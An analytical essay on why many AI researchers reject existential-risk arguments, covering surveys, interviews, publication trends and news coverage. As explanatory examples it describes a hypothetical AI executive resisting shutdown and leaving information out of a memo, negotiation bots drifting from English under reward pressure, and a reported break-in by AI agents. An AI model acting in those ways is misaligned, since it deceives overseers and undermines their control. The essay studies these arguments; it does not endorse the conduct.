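Most academics did not know the term "instrumental convergence", yet the fourth row shows that, surprisingly, they were nearly as likely as the safety researchers to expect drives towards self-preservation. The two groups differed much more over whether people could still switch the system off. If this is right, many academics already accept something like the conclusion of the instrumental convergence argument without having read it, but doubt that it would matter. However, the column for safety researchers seems to describe only seven people, since all nine of its published averages are multiples of one-seventh.

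### A correlation of −0.23

Field found that the more familiar respondents were with instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% believed future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

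In his conclusion, Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but his results don't support that. Squaring the correlation of −0.23 gives about 0.05, so familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.05 and −0.40. Many respondents also don't fit the pattern Field describes. Nearly three in ten of those who knew the concept well still thought AI would remain a tool, and most of those who did not know it well did not say it would.

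A correlation that explains a small share of the variance can still reflect a meaningful difference. If we assume that familiarity scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3 on Field's scale from 0 to 4, which fits his percentages, the correlation implies that someone who knows the concept well would score around 0.8 points lower on the "overstated" statement than someone who has never heard of it. People also rate their own knowledge inaccurately, and this noise makes the correlation look weaker than it is.

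The more serious problem is that the sample included safety researchers, who know their field's vocabulary and chose the field because they worry about catastrophe. Including even a few of them produces a correlation between knowledge and worry, whether or not knowledge influences other people's opinions.

A worked example with assumed familiarity scores shows how large this effect could be. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 9 work on safety, which is about their share of Field's sample. Of the other 91, 41 have never heard of instrumental convergence (a score of 0), 23 have only heard of it (1), 15 know a little about it (2), 10 know a fair amount (3) and 2 know it well (4), for an average of 1.0. Of the 9 safety researchers, 4 know a fair amount about it and 5 know it well, for an average of 3.56. Across all 100, 64% have never heard of the concept or have only heard of it, and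 21% know a fair amount about it or know it well, almost exactly as in the real survey.

Now take the opinions from Field's own results. The safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. Everyone together averaged 3.13, with a standard deviation of 1.19, so the others must have averaged about 3.28. Finally, assume that inside each group familiarity has nothing at all to do with opinion. The correlation across the whole sample is then

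*r* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*x*ₛ − *x*ₒ)(*y*ₛ − *y*ₒ) / (*σ*ₓ*σ*ᵧ),

where *p* is the share of safety researchers, *x*ₛ and *x*ₒ are the average familiarity scores of safety researchers and others, *y*ₛ and *y*ₒ are their average opinions, and *σ*ₓ and *σ*ᵧ are the standard deviations of familiarity and opinion across everybody. With these numbers,

*r* = 0.09 × 0.91 × (3.56 − 1.00) × (1.57 − 3.28) / (1.30 × 1.19) ≈ −0.23.

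Nine safety researchers in a group of a hundred are enough to produce the whole correlation, even if learning about instrumental convergence changes nobody's mind. If all nine score 3 instead, the correlation is still −0.19.

The example shows only that the correlation could arise this way, and another of Field's results suggests that this is not the full story. If the safety group had seven members, an average of 1.29 means that none of them agreed that people can always turn a misbehaving AI off. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and about 4 of those agreed with the statement. If all seven safety researchers were among the 26, removing them leaves roughly 4 of 19 who agreed, or about one in five, against 41% of people who knew the concept less well. A gap of about 20 points remains, down from 26, though with so few people it could be due to chance. Anyone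 with the raw data could settle the matter in a few minutes by recalculating the correlations for academics alone.

Even if academics who know the literature worry more about AI risk, reading it may not be the cause. People who already worry might be more likely to read it, while a researcher who finds the idea silly has no reason to look up scalable oversight. That would fit Krueger's observation that his colleagues do not know the arguments, but their ignorance would then be a result of their dismissal. Something else, such as friends in the field or a taste for speculative questions, might also lead a person both to read about AI risk and to take it seriously.

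Field's list also measures familiarity with terms, which isn't quite the same as knowledge of the ideas behind them. Empirical risk minimisation is the formal name for choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Almost anyone who has trained a classifier has done it, yet 43% of respondents had at most heard of the term. Only 37% knew the term "instrumental convergence" even a little, but 51% expected self-preservation and control drives to emerge in advanced systems, so at least 14% accepted something close to the claim without knowing its name. People can also pick up a term from a podcast without following the argument behind it. A quiz that asked respondents to pick out the argument's premises would have been a better test, though probably fewer would have finished it.

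### Four short texts

If ignorance of the arguments keeps researchers sceptical, showing them an argument should make some of them less sceptical. Field tested this by randomly assigning each respondent one of four passages, which took less than five minutes to read. The first came from Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* and contained the King Midas argument. The second came from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy. The third came from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner tells a vivid story about the near future. The fourth, from a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline because it mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

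Afterwards, respondents were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say that researchers should be concerned. Field does not claim that the texts caused this change, and he found no clear difference between the four groups. Readers of the *WIRED* article responded much like readers of the warnings, as expected if people answer slightly differently the second time regardless of what they read.

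Field suggests that people may be defensive about their worldviews and find it hard to revise them. A simpler explanation is that the sample was too small. Only 87 respondents got past the reading, which leaves about 22 for each text. If individual changes in a rating have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a reasonable assumption for a five-point scale, the true difference between two groups of 22 would have to be about 0.7 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is roughly 40% of the entire gap between academics and safety researchers on whether the risks are overstated, which is too large a change to expect from five minutes of reading. The experiment rules out a dramatic effect but could easily have missed a modest one.

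It also tested only limited exposure to the arguments, whereas Krueger needed ten years in the field to change his mind. A fairer test would give sceptics the full argument and answer their objections.

### Gates's interviews

In February and March 2022, about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates chose 92 of them from people with 2021 papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two big machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) contains the first eleven conversations and describes the method. Gates cold-emailed researchers, paid them for their time and talked to each for 40 to 60 minutes over Zoom.

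The interviews are now a historical source, since Gates used GPT-3 to illustrate how far AI had come. Some interviewees did not know what AI systems could do at the time. The interviews are valuable because Gates explained the arguments before asking people to judge them, so interviewees did not have to know any jargon.

The two most important arguments were the alignment problem and instrumental convergence. To explain the alignment problem, Gates described an AI chief executive whose owners tell it to maximise profit, avoid exploiting people, not run out of money and watch out for side effects. People do not know how to turn such wishes into something a machine can optimise. Gates then asked what the researcher thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. To explain instrumental convergence,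 Gates described the same AI chief executive noticing that its plans fail when somebody shuts it down, though nobody gave it a survival instinct. It needs human approval, and the humans want a one-page memo, so it leaves some information out. Gates asked whether systems like this would have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

Before these conversations, 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. The alignment figure drops to about 37% without the five recommended researchers, who had thought about alignment far more than most. A commenter on the published transcripts objected that many AI researchers are well aware of the arguments, and that many have read at least part of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject. Gates replied that most people in the larger sample had not heard of alignment and had not thought much about the world more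 than fifty years ahead. The commenter had read eleven transcripts, five of which were from the recommended researchers, which helps explain why the two impressions differed.

After hearing the alignment argument, 55 of the 95 researchers who responded called it valid at some point. This is a generous measure of agreement, because it includes anyone who ever said "valid", whatever else they said. Since 58 researchers called the argument invalid at some point, at least 18 said both in the same conversation, and at most 37 called it valid without ever calling it invalid. For the argument about shutdown, 55 of 91 said "valid" at some point and 51 said "invalid". Among the 68 academics who responded to both arguments, 44% accepted both.

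People who already knew of AI alignment were somewhat more likely to accept the alignment argument. The totals imply that about 64% of them accepted it, compared with about 53% (thirty people) of those who had never heard of the field. In a sample this size, that gap could easily be chance. Having heard of AI safety had a correlation of 0.19 with accepting the argument, slightly smaller than Field's figure. Gates's sample contained only a couple of people who worked on long-term safety, so they cannot have produced much of this correlation.

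Accepting the alignment argument correlated more strongly with expecting advanced AI to arrive at all, at 0.28. This suggests that some of the disagreement is about whether people can build such systems, which the alignment literature mostly takes for granted. A sceptic could know the research on scalable oversight well and still see no reason to expect the systems that need it.

The pattern across specialities fits the ignorance explanation, but it also fits a rival explanation based on research experience. In one breakdown, 57% of computer-vision researchers rejected the alignment argument, compared with 30% of researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. The vision researchers were also among the least likely to have heard of AI safety, and the reinforcement-learning researchers were among the most likely. The reinforcement-learning researchers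 may have rejected the argument less often because they had read more, or because they had spent years watching agents exploit badly written rewards and already knew about the problem without reading about it. Each group had only about 20 people, so the data provide little support for either explanation.

In Gates's data, researchers at better-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of 0.37. This is evidence against the idea, which sceptics sometimes suspect is true, that the arguments appeal mainly to people at the margins of the field. The correlation was the strongest between a researcher's background and acceptance of the arguments, but it was one of hundreds of comparisons, and a few of those will look strong by chance.

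### Five months later

At the end of July 2022 Gates emailed follow-up questions to 86 of the 97 interviewees, leaving out the eleven who had already agreed to publish their transcripts. Eighty-two (95%) replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take new action at work.

An hour of conversation with a well-prepared stranger still mattered to half of the researchers five months later, and almost all of those who took new action had never heard of AI alignment before the interview. At first sight, this is the best evidence that some researchers neglect the risk because nobody has explained it to them.

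But the follow-up question did not ask which way researchers' beliefs had changed. Of those who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of those who had not. Some in the second group may have accepted the argument later. Others may have worked out for the first time why they disagreed with it, and they would also have answered "yes".

Gates also had no comparison group. Between the interviews and the follow-up, these researchers also read the news, talked to colleagues and saw new models come out. They were answering an email from someone friendly who had paid them and was obviously interested in the subject, and some will have wanted to say something nice. None of those who reported new action were among the 13 researchers who had said they might be interested in working on alignment under the right conditions. Nearly all of those 13 had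 told Gates that they would need to learn more about the problem, or to have a more specific research question or an incentive.

The figures from the interviews are also rough. Gates did not ask everyone every question and tended to skip some when people seemed frustrated. One assistant labelled most of the answers, knowing what the interviewee had said elsewhere, and Gates did not check every label. In the interviews where the question came up, 24 of 58 researchers (41%) said they had changed their mind about something, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have done so. If nobody else changed their mind, the share among all 97 falls to 25%.

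Still, these interviews test the explanation more directly than anything in Field's survey, because the interviewers supplied the missing knowledge and recorded the responses. If ignorance were the whole explanation, most of the newcomers should have accepted both arguments, but only about half accepted the first. Many of the rest objected, for example, that developers would solve alignment problems in the normal course of building AI, or that people would catch them in testing. A person can come up with such objections within minutes of hearing the argument, and whether the objections are good is a separate question from whether the person has read the literature.

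### Where researchers would meet the arguments

Researchers mostly read papers from their own field's conferences and journals, which for a long time published little of the case for AI risk. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, nearly all of them peer-reviewed, found by searching two large databases up to November 2023 and by following references from influential work. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, meaning data that is corrupted or unlike the rest. The smallest of the eight categories, undesirable behaviour, included the work on systems that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, along with a few papers on existential risk.

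This is partly due to how they searched. They looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary engineering. They also left out most preprints and everything on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, the two websites where people who worry about AI risk do much of their arguing. Kasirzadeh concludes in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that equating AI safety with preventing extinction sidelines the engineers who are already fixing today's brittle systems. Judging by the review, a researcher who kept up with peer-reviewed work on AI safety until 2023 would have learned very little about why a system might resist shutdown, but a lot about noisy data and adversarial attacks. Some of the 76% who told Gates they had heard of AI safety may have been thinking of that kind of safety.

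*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) seems to show how much safety researchers work with others in the field. It maps co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one community or the other, and the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two.

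The study compares safety with AI ethics, the field concerned with bias, fairness and accountability. Its network leaves out the thousands of machine-learning researchers who work on neither, so it doesn't prove that safety researchers are isolated from the wider field. Some of its most striking figures are also weaker evidence of division than they first appear. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the top 1% of authors still lay on 53% of the paths, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with conflict between the two fields. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had work that touched on both subjects.

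Some insularity is normal in AI research. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) analysed citations between 2015 and 2024 and found that researchers in language processing, machine learning and computer vision each cite their own community 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would if they chose papers at random. So a vision researcher who has never read a paper on scalable oversight may not have read much about translation either. To show that safety research is unusually cut off, someone would have to count how often ordinary machine-learning papers cite it and compare that with figures like these. Roytburg and Miller deliberately studied co-authorship instead, because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence.

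Any separation between safety research and mainstream AI research has probably narrowed. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, as part of an argument that safety research ignores harm to Black communities. Silva defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and excluded general robustness. By this count, safety made up 0.5% of papers in 2020, 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics. About 97% of the safety papers appeared at mainstream machine learning and language conferences rather than specialist ethics ones, so researchers who attend NeurIPS today will come across many of them.

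The safety papers a researcher comes across will mostly be about methods. Silva found that 72% of safety papers dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. There were 113 papers on scalable oversight in six years. Agent foundations, the theoretical work on goals and incentives where an argument like instrumental convergence would most naturally belong, had 37, and scheming and deception had 14. Those last two add up to 51 papers, or about one in every 1,400. These counts understate what researchers read about such risks, because Silva gave each paper a single main topic based only on its abstract, and an interpretability paper may well spend its first page on why deceptive systems would be dangerous. But a researcher can now attend conferences, and even build a career in AI safety, without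 sitting down to read the case for existential risk.

This growth allows a crude test of whether exposure to safety research makes researchers more worried. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of safety papers at these conferences rose to more than two and a half times its earlier level. Over nearly the same period, the average probability of extinction or similar disempowerment that researchers gave AI Impacts rose by only about two percentage points. If more safety research were enough by itself to persuade sceptics, the rise should have been larger. Perhaps opinion takes longer to change, or perhaps papers about methods persuade nobody because they take the danger as given.

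## How have the news media covered AI danger?

A researcher who has never heard the case for AI risk at a conference has almost certainly seen some version of it in the news. News stories vary greatly in how accurately they report what experts said. Journalists have described a mild document as a plan to save humanity from machines, but they have also printed AI researchers' alarming statements verbatim.

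### The open letter of January 2015

A well-documented case of exaggeration began with the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter published on 11 January. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce existential risks, had just hosted about 70 researchers at a private conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. In four paragraphs, the signatories write that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and that researchers should study how to "reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". They add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and recommend more research to that end. They don't mention superintelligence or extinction, or warn that people might lose control of AI.

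The letter was mild enough that people who agreed on little else signed it. The signatories included Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro, as well as Oren Etzioni, who played down the threat from superintelligence after his 2016 poll, and Yann LeCun, who then headed Facebook's AI laboratory and is now one of the best-known sceptics.

Statt (2015) opened *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, a story for the technology site CNET, with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", which he said was decades away. He also wrote that the letter's signatories had pledged to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond humanity's control, but the letter contains no such pledge.

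The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was wrong, because the letter's signatories asked for more research and did not offer to restrain any. The article itself was better, and included the letter's hopes about disease and poverty and its line about systems doing what we want. But it opened with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, neither an AI researcher, and towards the end it repeated Hawking's remark from the previous month that AI could "spell the end of the human race". A hurried reader could easily mistake that for the letter's message.

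Other outlets went further. IFLScience ran a picture caption describing leading thinkers as acting to prevent "the creation of terminators", and Gizmodo's *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans* referred to mechanised Horsemen of the Apocalypse. Tight deadlines don't fully explain this coverage, because AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) came out on 12 January, the same day as the CNET story, with an accurate headline. AFP listed loss of control as one concern among several, alongside autonomous weapons and liability for self-driving cars. Its one error was to attribute these concerns to the letter itself instead of the longer research document attached to it.

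Later that week, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused journalists of lying. It pointed out that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who worked on the letter, and it interviewed two people who had been involved. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter and the research document, complained that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence, and AI taking over". He accepted that one could worry about this, but said it was "not that big of a worry for us". He was more interested in ensuring that systems with broad goals do not reach them in some wildly unexpected way. That concern is close to the first half of the technical case, so Selman shared some of its premises while objecting to the conclusion that journalists had led with.

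Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that the coverage was almost entirely about superintelligence. She said the organisers had wanted to show that AI researchers are responsible people trying to build beneficial systems.

The Popular Science writer soon had to add a correction. On 15 January, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Musk announced a $10 million gift for research grants that the institute would administer. In an update, the writer admitted to having "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence", or perhaps to having underestimated how panicked Musk was. Evidence of that interest had been available from the start. The research document had a section on superintelligence, and the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015),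 a notice about two signatories on its staff, described the institute as focusing on risks from human-level AI.

CNET and the BBC misreported the letter but had a fair idea of what worried its organisers. Popular Science read the letter correctly but misjudged the organisers. Whether signatories had reason to feel misrepresented depended on why they had signed. Someone who wanted mortgage software that respects privacy, one of the examples in Popular Science, had plenty of reason, while Bostrom had rather little.

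The institute does not seem to have resented the coverage. Its own announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), lists 13 outlets as examples, including CNET, the BBC and Popular Science. But some of the damage lasted. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the research document published as a paper, notes that people had called the agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI", and vigorously disputes the label.

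### The chatbots that invented a language

Two and a half years later, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down a pair of chatbots because they had started talking in a language of their own. The story came from a June 2017 paper by Mike Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook's AI laboratory. *Deal or No Deal?* described how they trained chatbots to negotiate. Two bots had to divide a few books, hats and balls, and each had its own private values for the items. The bots first learned to imitate several thousand negotiations between people, then practised on each other, with a reward based on the value of the items they ended up with.

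When the team let both bots adapt during this practice, their messages drifted from English into strings of repeated words. The reward did not favour sentences that a person could read. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they let only one bot adapt. The paper mentions this only briefly.

At the end of July, *The Independent* and many other outlets picked up the story and reported that Facebook had been forced to switch off robots. Some ran headlines about engineers panicking. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He replied that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI, because if it were, every researcher who stops a program would be shutting one down.

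An accurate story would have illustrated the technical case. The researchers wanted good deals in readable English, but the score measured only the deals, so the readable English disappeared. This was a small, harmless version of the cleaning robot's problem. Newspapers conveyed the fear but omitted the mechanism, which was the only part relevant to whether people should be afraid.

### A resignation in September 2026

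On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed. He replied, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

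Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces these posts. Coxon's had 24.1 million views on X and Hubinger's had 40.2 million, so a great many people read them directly rather than through a journalist. Most of the alarm in the article comes from the posts, but its full title goes slightly beyond them by describing nine experts as warning that AI could kill us all "very soon". One of the nine, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote that he did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction, and Hubinger's "next decade" runs until 2036.

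The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* quotes Coxon and Hubinger correctly. It then briefly explains how an AI system might do harm while pursuing a goal people gave it, and why optimists expect people to catch such problems in time. It also mentions the cynics' view that companies stress the danger to attract regulation that would hold back competitors. This is decent reporting that gives readers at least an outline of the technical argument.

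But the summary above the article, the only part many readers look at, mistakenly attributes an estimate of more than 10% "this decade" to Anthropic's safety researchers. The number was Hubinger's personal estimate, and whoever wrote the summary seems to have combined it with Coxon's deadline. A 10% chance of extinction by 2030 is much more alarming than the same chance by 2036.

Despite these errors, the extreme angle in the 2026 coverage came from Hubinger, who heads alignment science at one of the leading companies. In 2015, by contrast, Selman could fairly tell a reporter that the press had gone looking for one. A sceptic can answer that Hubinger is mistaken, but journalists did not invent his claim.

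### How often do the news media mention extinction?

Three prominent cases can't show what readers usually see. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify articles that described harm from AI and sort the harms into categories. It found descriptions of harm in 16,312 articles, or 38%. An article could fall into more than one category.

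| Kind of harm | Share of articles that described harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance and effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images and hate speech | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

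The existential category therefore contained about 1,180 articles, a little under 3% of those the team collected. The share is probably higher among articles that are mainly about AI, because the team's keyword search will have caught many that mention AI only in passing.

GPT-4o did not sort the harms very reliably. Its agreement with human coders averaged only 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team kept the six categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the harms that the human coders had put there, but in some categories that met this threshold, only 60-odd per cent of its labels were right. Suppose existential risk was one of these, with 63% of labels correct and 70% of true cases found. The corrected share would be about 7.2% × 0.63 / 0.70 ≈ 6.5%. The two kinds of error would largely cancel out, so the 7.2% figure is rough but probably not wildly wrong.

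A more important limitation is that the collection stops in October 2024, long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face or Coxon resigned, so the share may well be higher today. The team also downloaded only about a quarter of the articles it wanted, largely because of paywalls, so the sample leans towards free news sites.

Outlets with a right-wing bias mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-wing ones (9.1% of articles describing harm against 6.8%). The same team noticed a related difference in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of 31,252 articles from six countries. Its category "AI system safety, failures and limitations" covered about 20% of the American articles. In left-wing outlets the category tended to mean products that don't work properly, such as ChatGPT guardrails that people can easily break,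 while in right-wing outlets it tended to mean extinction or the loss of control over civilisation. The paper gives examples of this difference but no counts. Still, the examples suggest that two people can read a lot of news about "AI safety" and have different subjects in mind.

Newspapers reported concerns about losing control of AI long before ChatGPT. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) recounts that Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times* and found these concerns growing, alongside hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. But there may have been little of this reporting until fairly recently. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses the archive of *The Wall Street Journal* to show that the share of articles related to any kind of AI risk stayed low before 2016.

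Krueger says his colleagues were already dismissing the risk around 2012. If *The Wall Street Journal* is typical, there were few news stories about AI danger for them to react against at that time. They had all seen the films, though, and one financial newspaper is thin evidence about the whole press. Still, sensational news coverage seems to explain attitudes formed after 2015 better than earlier ones.

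### Industry sources and the tone of coverage

The research that Nielsen reviews in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* mostly describes a press that is too friendly to the technology. AI researchers often complain about the press. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, recalls that the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton once called media coverage of AI "sensationalised crap", and says many computer scientists in industry grumble privately about relentless negativity and an obsession with killer robots. He agrees that such articles exist.

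*UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, from Nielsen's own Reuters Institute, summarises a 2018 study of eight months of reporting in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the journalists' sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. Nielsen cites similar work from Canada, where researchers found technology news optimistic and critical voices rare. He also cites a review in which Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues examined 30 published studies and concluded that coverage was largely positive about AI and treated it mainly as an economic subject.

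Most of that research predates the boom in generative AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies what she calls the "AI panic", describes the coverage since then very differently. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she argues that dystopian stories have far outweighed utopian ones. She cites *TIME*'s June 2023 cover, "The end of humanity", and a study of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% were about positive uses of AI. Her main complaint is that reporters quote predictions of catastrophe without telling readers about the movements and donors behind them.

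Weiss-Blatt's essay is advocacy and she picked her examples to make a case, but the 13% is a real finding. The other 87% of headlines were not necessarily about doom, since a headline about students cheating with ChatGPT or one announcing a lawsuit isn't positive either. She also quotes Nicholas Diakopoulos, a communication scholar, on the "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding of AI. He and two other researchers later found existential risk in 7.2% of the articles that described harm. Both observations can be right, because stories can resemble a film even if there are few of them.

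Studies that cover the years since ChatGPT tend to find caution in the news, with little sign of panic:

- Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed three leading American dailies and found that reporters stressed everyday uses and present effects over speculative futures. The tone was more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools.
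- The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. Their reporting was more critical and nuanced than earlier accounts had assumed.
- Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, tracked Dutch coverage of ChatGPT and saw no clear sign of a moral panic in it.

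Some of the negativity in AI coverage also has little to do with AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares the lessons that news stories about AI convey in different parts of the world. North American stories stress caution more than stories elsewhere, but much of the gap disappears after controlling for the general negativity of the language, and North American articles that are not mainly about AI are also more negative. A researcher in California who feels that newspapers are hostile to the field may be noticing how negatively American newspapers write about most things.

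It seems likely that coverage was mostly friendly and commercial until about 2022 and has since become more wary, focusing mostly on ordinary harms such as lost jobs and deception. This doesn't support the claim that the press was preoccupied with doom, at least up to late 2024. The studies of industry sources also need to be interpreted with some care today. In 2018, a story that relied on people from AI companies was usually about a product. But Coxon had worked for two AI companies and Hubinger still worked for one, so a researcher who counted sources would have classified much of the extinction coverage of September 2026 as industry-led.

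### Clicks and pictures

Counting articles gives every story the same weight, even though some are read much more than others. Weiss-Blatt reports that, according to the *Guardian* journalist Steve Rose, the newspaper's piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its piece on best-case scenarios. An essay on "God-like AI" by the investor Ian Hogarth was the most-read story in the *Financial Times* on the day it came out.

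Suppose that articles about existential risk make up 3% of AI coverage and that each of them gets five times as many readers as an average article on anything else. Their share of all reading would then be

0.03 × 5 / (0.03 × 5 + 0.97) ≈ 13%.

So about one in eight of the AI articles people read would be about extinction, compared with one in 33 of those journalists write. The factor of five comes from a single pair of articles, so this is only an illustration. Still, the difference helps explain how content analysts can find few doom stories while researchers remember many. Higher readership also gives editors a reason to commission more of them. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, says shallow or sensational stories take fewer resources to produce and often attract more attention.

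Allaham and colleagues also analysed only the text of articles, so they would have counted a calmly written report under a photograph of a metal skull as calm. Nielsen mentions articles that carry a still of the T-600, a robot from the *Terminator* films, and the IFLScience caption shows how a picture can introduce an idea that a letter's signatories never raised.

Research on the images used to illustrate AI has mostly described them without counting them. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal observed in *The Whiteness of AI* (2020) that image searches and stock photographs tend to represent AI as a humanoid robot, usually a white one. Better Images of AI, a project that offers editors free alternatives, also criticizes pictures of glowing brains and streams of blue code. Good estimates of how many news stories about AI danger use a Terminator or similar image are hard to find, so the common claim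 that "every" article does is best taken as a joking exaggeration with some truth in it.

Pictures of robots, even friendly ones, give readers the wrong idea of the danger, because the systems in the technical case need no bodies. *Scary Robots*, a nationally representative British survey published by Cave, Kate Coughlan and Dihal in 2019, found that 42% of respondents gave a plausible definition of AI and 25% thought it meant robots. The survey did not establish where they got this idea, and films must be at least as likely a source as newspapers. AI researchers don't confuse AI with robots, but they see the same pictures above articles about their own work, often next to quotations from people they have never heard of.

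## Does sensational coverage lead researchers to reject the serious arguments?

Sensational coverage could turn researchers against the serious arguments in at least four ways. They might mistake the press's version for the real argument, judge the argument by the celebrities who repeat it, resent it as an accusation against their field, or stop listening after too many false alarms. No study seems to have measured any of these effects in AI researchers. Field's reading experiment comes closest, but it was too small to detect a modest effect and did not include a sensational news story. Most of the direct evidence is therefore testimony, much of it from people who want their colleagues to worry more.

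### Mistaking the press version for the argument

Researchers who know the safety arguments only from the press are likely to object to ideas that appear only in press coverage, such as machines that hate people. Those objections should disappear once somebody explains the technical arguments.

Some well-known objections fit this description. Russell's article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, based on his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, quotes LeCun's remark that AIs have no reason to have "self-preservation instincts, jealousy, etc." unless people build them in. It also quotes the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who thinks AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Both would be good replies to a film about a jealous machine, but they don't answer the technical argument, in which a system avoids shutdown only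 because it can't finish its task once it is off. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that the media misrepresent the risk as machines spontaneously becoming conscious and malevolent.

Sceptics also bring up films without prompting. Experts wrote in a report for AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, that "unlike in the movies" there was no race of superhuman robots on the horizon. The cryptography expert Matthew Green described part of the AI safety community as "people who saw Terminator too many times". His remark prompted Drezner to ask, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, why the films come up so often. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019 and found that most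 of them often referred to science fiction. One roboticist said she would settle for a successful domestic helper, without "visions of robots taking over the world".

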